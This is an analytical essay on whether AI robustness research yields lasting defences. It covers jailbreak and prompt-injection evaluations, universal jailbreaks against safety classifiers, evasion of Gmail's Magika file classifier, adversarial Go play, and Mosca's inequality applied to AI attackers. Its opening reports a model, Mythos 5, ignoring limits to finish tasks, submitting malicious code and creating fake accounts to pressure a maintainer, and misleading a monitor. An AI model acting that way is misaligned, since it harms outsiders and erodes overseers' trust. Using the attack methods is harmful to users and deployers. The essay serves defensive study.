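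Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly while pursuing their task. It found no attempt to conceal their actions or evade oversight, and no aims beyond the exercise. Less reassuringly, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. But this difference appeared in later questioning, and Anthropic considers it small.

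The incidents are good evidence that models will ignore limits to finish a task, but poor evidence about whether models will work against their own safeguards, because in these exercises the models were told to attack something and the relevant safeguards were off. The accounts also come from a company assessing its own products, though it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

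A separate incident in July, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5, provides some outside evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted.

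The model deceived a stranger who stood in the way of the task, not the people overseeing the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation, and the model often attacked even where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies.

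Newer models still do severely harmful things, but less often. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it thinks it should have trained Mythos 5 on certain tasks that are impossible to complete properly and that reward a model for accepting failure. A version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This supports Pope's view that developers can often fix a model by changing how they train it, without treating it as an enemy.

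Overseers need to be reliable even when a model does not intend to deceive them. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, which would probably have persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors that nothing was wrong, even though Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to mislead the monitor.

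## Whether the research produces defences that hold

Preparing for any of these attackers is worthwhile only if it produces defences that last. It may also be unnecessary if AI systems become hard to attack simply by becoming more capable. The longest record of whether defences last comes from image classifiers, which researchers have been trying to defend for more than a decade.

### The record on image classifiers

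In a talk to alignment researchers, Nicholas Carlini put the number of papers on adversarial examples at over 9,000. Adam Gleave's talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024) put it at 10,000. Many of these papers proposed defences that other researchers soon broke. In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and broke six completely and one partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks, and broke all thirteen.

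Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences as teaching examples, so their result is not a failure rate for the whole field. But Nasr and colleagues point out that variants of simple, known attacks were often enough to break the defences they studied, which suggests that many designers had not tested their defences very hard.

Adversarial training has lasted better. In April 2026, a 2024 entry by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues still led the RobustBench leaderboard. Its accuracy under attack was about 74%, roughly 28 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, though the two tests differ somewhat. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that larger models and more data would raise accuracy under attack to about 90% at most. They also estimated that people would do no better, because some of the permitted changes alter what a tiny picture shows.

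That leaves about 16 points to gain on a benchmark of photographs 32 pixels wide, sorted into ten categories. Carlini says progress on it has plateaued, which is a poor result for thousands of papers on such a small problem.

Adversarial training has probably held up because the defender keeps generating new attacks against the model as it changes. Nasr and colleagues report that training on a fixed collection of attacks fails quickly, for both images and text. Even training on newly generated attacks protects a model only against the kinds of attack it was trained on.

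### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported that they had tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with four kinds of attack. One used gradients to change a piece of text step by step. Another trained a language model to attack by rewarding it for progress. In the third, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, which attracted more than 500 people.

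| How the defence works | Defences | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model more careful instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 to 100% |
| Adds a separate model as a filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Adds a separate model as a filter | PIGuard | 71% |
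| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign's designers had measured an attack success rate of 2% with a fixed set of attacks, compared with 96% here. The percentages in the table come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

The results can't be used to rank the attacks, because the researchers chose whichever method they expected to work best on each defence. The fairest comparison covers the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated rewriting method attempted. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the automated method succeeded in 69%. Much of the contestants' advantage came from how many of them there were, since up to 500 people tried each scenario and the automated method had a single run. Of the three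 people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the automated method beat the other two.

Nasr and colleagues used gradient attacks against only one defence, RPO, where they worked 96% of the time. But they consider such attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text. This fits the sceptics' slogan that real attackers don't compute gradients, though it does not make the defences any safer.

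The researchers allowed their attacker a large amount of computing power, but the rewriting method seldom needed many attempts. They tried it on 32 combinations of a model and a defence, including four models with no added defence. The median successful attack took fewer than 100 queries in all but one combination, where it took 110. These medians exclude the scenarios where the attack never worked. Even so, the method produced many attacks of the kind Grosse and colleagues had asked researchers to look for, which need fewer than 100 queries, a number an ordinary criminal could manage.

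Other parts of the set-up favoured the attackers. The rewriting method received the filters' confidence scores, which a real service might hide. The trained attacker started from a private model without safety training and made 32 separate series of five attempts for each case. Few criminals could do the same, although they could retrain an open model.

Attackers also did better when they knew how a defence worked. MELON runs a model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and looks for actions that appear in both runs. On one open model, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this method and 95% of the time when the attacker knew it fully. Keeping the method secret therefore stopped some attacks, but far too few to make secrecy a reliable defence.

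PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and the sceptics make much the same case for modest defences.

Some defences against prompt injection do work. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent plans all its steps before it reads anything from outsiders. A hidden instruction can't change a plan that already exists, so their attacks would have failed against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios. Such an agent is less useful, however, because it can't do a job like "read this email and do what my colleague asks".

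### Safeguards that take longer to break

A company may care more about how long an expert takes to break its safeguards than about whether the expert can eventually do it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, and concentrated on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

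This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it compares only two systems in one of the best-defended areas. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours, so the improvement probably matters most against people with little skill, since a state could easily pay for a day of expert work.

Protection was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much effort companies put into each area. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May 2026, AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That may mean strong protection has spread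 beyond biology, although the figures come from different models.

Much of the improvement comes from layers of classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7%. The second version increases it by about 1%. It first runs a check on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier that reads both the question and the answer. Over a month of real use, the second version refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

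Anthropic's testers spent 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the newer system without finding a universal jailbreak. Some attacks on the classifiers also lowered the model's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, so an attacker who got an answer might not have been able to trust it.

In February 2026, however, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The queries cost about $330 for Anthropic's classifiers and $210 for OpenAI's. These prices exclude most of the work. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help.

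The attack also needed 660,000 queries in one case and 800,000 in the other. For the OpenAI test, AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it thinks OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary account that triggered so many warnings. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries, because a better classifier that judges each exchange separately may not be enough. Redwood Research's containment plan relied on bans for a similar reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have added countermeasures against this particular attack.

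*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, gives the most direct comparison of companies. In July 2026, the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 that experts had put together. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
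|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so the zeros show only that two models withstood combinations of fixed, mostly public techniques. A month earlier, Europa Press's *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher got past Fable 5's filters in less than two days and extracted instructions for cyberattacks and chemical processes.

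According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, other developers already use defences against every weakness found in the two weaker models. If so, more research would do little for those models' users until their developers adopt the existing defences. This also supports the research, which produced defences that worked against common attacks when companies paid for them.

### A defence that reached Gmail

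The best-documented case of an academic attack leading to a working defence involves Gmail, which uses a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, published in October 2025, describes how researchers made Magika misclassify files, so that a malicious PDF might never reach the PDF scanner.

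Google had publicly released Magika with the same weights it used in Gmail, which gave any attacker white-box access. The researchers adapted a gradient method first developed for jailbreaking chatbots. By changing 13 bytes in places that did not affect how a file worked, they fooled Magika 90% of the time. They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their own accounts. This required removing the ".pdf" ending from its name and choosing a file that common antivirus programs did not recognise. Both conditions would have made a real attack harder, and the 90% rate does not account for them.

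Keeping a retrained version of Magika private reduced the success rate of a 10-byte attack from about 90% to 35%, but an attacker could regain much of that success by training several copies and attacking them all together. Adversarial training against 10-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. With so many emails to check, even a two-point drop in accuracy would affect a lot of people.

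The defence that worked best uses a secret key and one step of a standard encryption method to scramble each file before the private model reads it. The researchers simulated an attacker who trained 512 copies of the model with different keys. When this attacker changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Scrambling a file takes less than a millionth of a second, and Google now uses the defence in Gmail.

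The defence does not stop somebody who steals the private model or can send Gmail a very large number of test files. The researchers also acknowledge that a malware writer has no reason to stop at 50 bytes. They aimed to make the attack hard enough that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of the system. They achieved that, though there is no sign that criminals had ever used the original attack.

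### Whether capability brings robustness

Developers might not need special defences if more capable models made fewer mistakes under attack. The game of Go is a good test of this idea, because programs play far better than any human, the rules never change and everyone agrees on what counts as losing.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Although it was not a good Go player, it won by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudged, often involving a group of stones in a ring. People could learn the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

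In 2024, Gleave and others tested three defences against the ring trick: a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of it, a version put through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and programs with a different kind of neural network. Some of these resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with new versions of the trick. If repeated training does not remove one known weakness from a Go program, developers should not expect high average performance to protect a chatbot, whose possible inputs are far more varied.

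Studies of model size support the same conclusion. Gleave's talk describes tests on language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained to sort text into two categories. On spam detection, the attack success rate fell from about 90% for the smallest models to about 10% for the largest. This drop required a roughly thousandfold increase in size, and on some other tasks size made little difference.

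Adversarial training was a much more efficient use of computing power. Doubling the compute used for it doubled the compute an attacker needed for the same success rate. But the defender was using orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker. If the ratio were 1,000 to 1, to pick a number for illustration, a developer who spent $10 million on adversarial training would raise the price of an attack to $10,000, which would deter spammers but not an intelligence service.

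AISI found that models' capability, measured by a science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public contest. It concluded that robustness depends mainly on how much developers invest in safeguards.

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has given more encouraging results. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that attacks on its reasoning models often became less successful as the models spent more time thinking, even without training against those attacks. Some kinds of attack were exceptions. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues gave mixed results. In one scenario without added defences, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 10.7% when the model reasoned first. In another, reasoning raised the rate from 2.7% to 5.0%. Contestants chose which challenges to work on and how hard to try, so the comparisons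 are not controlled, but they are a reason not to treat reasoning as a general defence.

The latest figures, from November 2026, compare attackers and defenders of different strengths. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of an attacking model work together and share notes. The attackers had to make an agent take a specific action unrelated to its user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading during a conversation about tutoring. Most of these actions were harmless, so the test measured whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source rather than whether it recognises danger. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which each Gemini model withstood 150 attempts, with Google's protections outside the model switched off.

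| Defending model | Attacker is the same model | Attacker is Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 87% |

If attackers and defenders always had the same model, defenders would have gained a great deal between the first and last rows, though not at every step. But companies often keep a model in service after attackers have moved on to a better one. If a company still used Gemini 3.8 Flash when Argon became available to attackers, its protection would have fallen from 73% to 34%. Argon withstood only 66% of attacks when the attackers had 320 attempts.

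Capability alone does not explain the defenders' gains. Three capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood the full set of attempts in only 1% of scenarios. Argon's resistance to attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 100% to 92% when the attacker was shown Argon's reasoning. Extra reasoning may therefore protect a model less when attackers can read it.

Another of their experiments shows how much the results depend on the test. On 80 older scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had also used, attackers running on GLM-5.3 beat Gemini 3.6 Flash only six times within 25 attempts. On the new scenarios, with 150 attempts and the outside protections switched off, GLM-5.3 beat Gemini about 89% of the time. A company could describe Gemini 3.6 Flash as quite secure or almost defenceless, depending on which figure it published.

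### What carries over to later systems

Research on today's systems produces defences, methods for testing them, and knowledge of what designers should not rely on. Of these, specific defences have stayed useful for the shortest time. Even the researchers who protected Magika are unsure whether scrambling would work on tasks with subtler patterns.

The idea behind adversarial training has outlasted the models trained with it. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red alongside the models it attacked, using much the same method as Mądry and colleagues, but with attacks generated by a language model instead of computed from gradients. This suggests that work on a defence can be useful preparation even if the defended system is obsolete by the time a strong attacker arrives.

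The principle of adaptive testing has carried over well, but individual tests soon stop finding failures. Fixed sets of prompt injections had stopped working on leading models by 2025. By autumn 2026, attacks taken from a large human contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues then found many new failures with a stronger attacker. They could find only one openly available adaptive attacker for comparison, because most researchers had kept their code or attacking models private for fear of misuse. Testers may therefore have to rebuild their tools for each generation of models, although automated attackers like those in *Claudini* could reduce that work.

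Findings about which defences fail have carried over best from one technology to the next. Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that an attacker could fool an image classifier and its detector at the same time. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in filters for language models. The earlier result gave good reason to doubt these filters before anyone tested them.

Designers can defend a system by taking important decisions away from the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A check in ordinary program code, which examined each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This approach suits secrets that a program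 can recognise, such as a password. It would be much less reliable against dangerous advice, which a model can phrase in endless ways.

Such knowledge can also become outdated. Gemini 4 Argon withstood nearly every attack from the three weaker Gemini models, which would have surprised someone who decided in 2025 that no model could resist adaptive prompt injections by itself.

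## How much early research a future attacker justifies

Only some research on today's systems will still be useful when stronger attackers arrive, so "prepare early" is incomplete advice. Cryptographers have faced a similar problem for decades. They know a large quantum computer would break the encryption behind most internet traffic, but not when anyone will build one, and they have a simple test for when to start replacing that encryption.

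### Mosca's inequality

The test bears the name of Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Let x be how long data must stay secret, y the time needed to change to a new system, and z the time until an attacker can break the old one. Trouble follows if

$$x+y>z$$

Suppose a hospital has to keep each record secret for ten years and needs five years to change its encryption, and attackers will be able to break the old method in 12 years. If the hospital starts the change today, it will send its last record under the old method in year five. That record should stay secret until year 15, but an attacker who kept a copy can read it from year 12. To prevent this, the hospital would have had to start three years ago.

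The secrecy period matters because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, therefore wanted systems that protect long-term secrets to change soonest. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already copying data to decrypt later. The time needed to change matters because encryption is built into so many other things. Engineers can patch a software bug once they find it, but a replacement for broken encryption generally takes years to develop, according to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing*.

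The US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for replacement encryption methods in 2016 and published the first three standards eight years later (NIST, 2024). A 2026 executive order moved the deadline for federal agencies to finish the change from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), though *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives the deadline as 2031. Even with the 2030 deadline, the whole process takes 14 years. If an agency switched in 2030 and its files had to stay secret for ten years, they would be safe only if nobody could break the old encryption before 2040.

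On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards, which use different mathematics. Both had planned to move their own systems to those standards several years later, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

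This is a good argument for early preparation, because cryptographers preparing for quantum computers also produced a defence against a threat most of them were not planning for. It also suggests that people can speed up installing a defence much more easily than inventing one. Companies could bring forward their plans because eight years of standards work had already produced a defence they could install.

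The new standards may not last either. In November, Anthropic had shared a separate result, a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics that two of them use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than older attacks, which are themselves far from practical. The group expects the attack to improve, but still recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because delay would leave people relying on encryption that is easier to break. It also wants standards based on more varied mathematics, and systems that let their owners replace a cryptographic method quickly. Early research can lead people to choose the wrong defence, and being able to replace it limits the harm.

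### The inequality for AI systems

For attacks on AI, x can be the time today's models stay in use, y the time it takes to develop and install a defence, and z the time until an attacker is both able and willing to attack. Models that companies install just before the defence is ready will lack it and stay in use for another x years. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the test.

| Attacker and target | x | y | z | Result |
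|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state hides instructions in email to a ministry's AI agent | 3 years | 4 years | 2 years | 5 years late |
| Criminals use automated attackers against a company's hosted chatbot | 6 months | 18 months | 1 year | 1 year late |
| A misaligned system deceives the overseer model that checks it | 6 months | 3 years | 5 years | 18 months to spare |

The ministry could halve its delay without any new research by arranging to replace its model every six months instead of every three years. The company's result depends mostly on z, the time before criminals would bother to attack its model. Sceptics would estimate z at much more than a year, because simple jailbreaks still work on other companies' models. If z were three years, the company would have a year to spare.

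The last row depends on what counts as an attack. A model that deliberately deceives its overseer may be years away or never appear. But training already searches for the overseer's errors, even when the model has no intent to deceive. For that pressure z is zero, and the 18 months to spare become a delay of three and a half years.

For released weights, x depends on who chooses the model. A ministry that runs an open model wants protection, so it will install a better version when one appears, and x is finite. Somebody who wants help with a weapon will keep the old, unprotected copy for as long as it is useful. x then has no limit, so x + y exceeds z whatever y and z are, and no starting date for the research is early enough to protect copies already downloaded. A developer can only have the defence ready before releasing the next model, or withhold that model.

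A single number for z also hides how uncertain the date is. If the attacker has the same chance h of arriving each year, the chance of trouble is

$$P(z<x+y)=1-(1-h)^{x+y}$$

If h is 5% and x + y is ten years, the attacker has a 40% chance of arriving within those ten years, even though the average wait is 20 years. Postponing the work by a year raises that chance to 43%. Whether those three percentage points justify starting now depends on how much damage the attacker would do and what the researchers would otherwise accomplish in that year.

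### How quickly the attacker's date can move

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours when a program can check the answers.

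Suppose developing some attack takes an expert 1,000 hours. The length of task that a model has an even chance of completing would have to grow 37-fold, or 5.2 doublings, which would take about 19 months. If each doubling took twice as long, it would take just over three years. An even chance may be enough for an attacker, who can run the model several times and keep the attack that works.

The 19-month estimate depends more on the pace of progress than on its starting point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the task lengths might be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the estimate by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would move the estimate by about two months at most.

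A larger problem is that METR's tasks may be unlike an attacker's work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times what OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times what Google reported. Models would need about a year and a half to make up a gap of that size at the pace of METR's trend, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that tenfold increases in task length are not all equally difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a trend that includes the easier stretch may exaggerate later progress.

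Attackers may nevertheless benefit from the faster trend, because a program can often check whether an attack worked, particularly a prompt injection. Models do worse where success requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good test of a defence seems more like designing an evaluation than like finding one attack that works. AI could therefore shorten z before it does much to shorten y, although defenders can also use automated attacks in their tests.

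None of this shows when an attacker will be willing to act. Spectre, for example, has gone almost unused for years. METR's trend can give a rough earliest date for an attack that depends on skilled work, but the attack may come much later.

### What one more researcher is worth

Mosca's inequality can show that work should begin now, but not whether it needs five people or 5,000. It does not account for the severity of an attack, so it gives the same answer for a chatbot that attackers can make rude as for one that can help them build a weapon. It also leaves out what else the researchers could work on. If the delay is so long that a defence would arrive years after most of the damage, it may be better to spend the money on containing the attacker or replacing vulnerable systems than on more research.

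A rough estimate of the value of one more researcher is

$$V=p\,L\,r\,k-A$$

Here p is the chance that an attacker comes and uses the kind of attack the research addresses. L is the loss the attacker would cause, and r is the share of that loss that one more researcher's work would prevent if systems stayed as they are. Carry-over, k, is the share of the benefit that remains on the systems in use when the attacker arrives. A is what the same researcher would achieve elsewhere. Raff and colleagues' cost model is for deciding whether a company should buy an existing robust model, while this estimate concerns whether somebody should try to invent a better one.

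The share r should fall as a field fills, because the first researchers take the most promising ideas. Suppose that each doubling of the number of researchers, n, prevents a further share d of the loss. One more person then prevents about

$$r\approx\frac{1.44\,d}{n}$$

One possible pattern is that an extra researcher adds a tenth as much in a field ten times as large. This would underestimate the value of extra researchers in a field that needs a large team before it can achieve anything.

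The table compares two lines of research, again with invented numbers.

| | Small changes to images | Adaptive testing of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers use the method (p) | 5% | 50% |
| Loss they would cause (L) | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Further loss prevented by each doubling of the field (d) | 2% | 2% |
| Carry-over (k) | 25% | 25% |
| Researchers already working on it (n) | 1,000 | 200 |
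| Benefit of one more researcher, before subtracting A | about $7,000 | about $360,000 |

If the same person could do $200,000 worth of good elsewhere, adding a researcher to work on small image changes would be a net loss of about $193,000, while adding one to work on testing agents would be a net gain of about $160,000. The fiftyfold difference in benefit comes from a tenfold difference in p and a fivefold difference in n.

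The values of p differ because real attacks have included prompt injections, while there is no reason in the record to expect attackers to limit themselves to small image changes. Assuming equal carry-over favors the image work. That work has already given language-model developers adversarial training and adaptive testing, but another thousand papers on the same problem may not produce two more ideas as useful. The formula leaves out what the image work teaches about how models process images.

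With these numbers, research on testing agents could grow from 200 people to about 360 before the next person would do more good elsewhere. For research on small image changes, the limit is 36 people. But both limits are directly proportional to p, L, d and k. If each of the four could be wrong by a factor of three, the right number of people to test agents could be anywhere from four to 29,000. The comparison between the two lines of research is more reliable, because an error in the size of the loss, for example, would affect both.

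Even if a possible catastrophe makes L very large, robustness research still has to be compared with other work that may prevent the same catastrophe, because L is then just as large in A. If a researcher could either make a model resist jailbreaks or help to keep its weights from being stolen, and both would prevent the same attack, the better choice is the one that prevents the larger share of the loss, however great the loss is. FAR.AI preferred fault tolerance to robustness on similar grounds, because few people had worked on it. O'Gara's limit of 5 or 10% of AI safety work is also a judgement about the alternatives as much as about the danger.

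Early research is most useful against attackers who arrive late enough for it to have succeeded but soon enough for it to still apply. An attacker who arrives next month will come before the research is finished, and one who arrives much later will face different systems. If the value that carries over to new systems halves every three years, work done now keeps half its value against an attacker three years away but only about 6% against one 12 years away. For more distant attackers, general knowledge about how defences fail is more useful than a defence for a particular model, because it has carried over best so far.

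### The size of the field

The available paper counts show that adversarial machine learning is a large field, but not how many people work on each problem. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) put the field's output at more than 2,300 papers in six years. Carlini and Gleave later gave totals of 9,000 and 10,000 papers on adversarial examples. These counts may cover different topics and periods, so it is uncertain how much the field grew.

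Apruzzese and colleagues examined only the 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 (less than 6%) were about adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those 88 studied only deep learning. The field looks much smaller by this count than by Carlini's, probably because most of the papers appear at machine-learning conferences or only online.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort, because some papers take far more work than others and companies leave much of their work unpublished. To use the formula, a funder would need to know how many people work on each kind of attack, how much funding they have and how much they have recently achieved. Paper counts don't provide any of these numbers, so they can't show whether the field as a whole is too large.

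They do give some reason to question how researchers divide their effort. When Anderson wrote, almost 90% of the companies and government bodies in a recent survey had said they were not equipped to protect their machine-learning models. Anderson, then at Microsoft, had led tests there and found that ordinary measures such as access control still did the most to protect these systems. In the inequality, much of y may be the time organisations take to adopt existing defences, which another paper on a new attack does little to shorten.

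Better estimates of z would also help. The cryptographers at CIRG want AI companies to report what they tried to break, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Researchers now hear mostly about the attacks that worked. Similar reports on attacks against AI models would let them see whether the effort needed to break a given defence is halving every year or barely falling.
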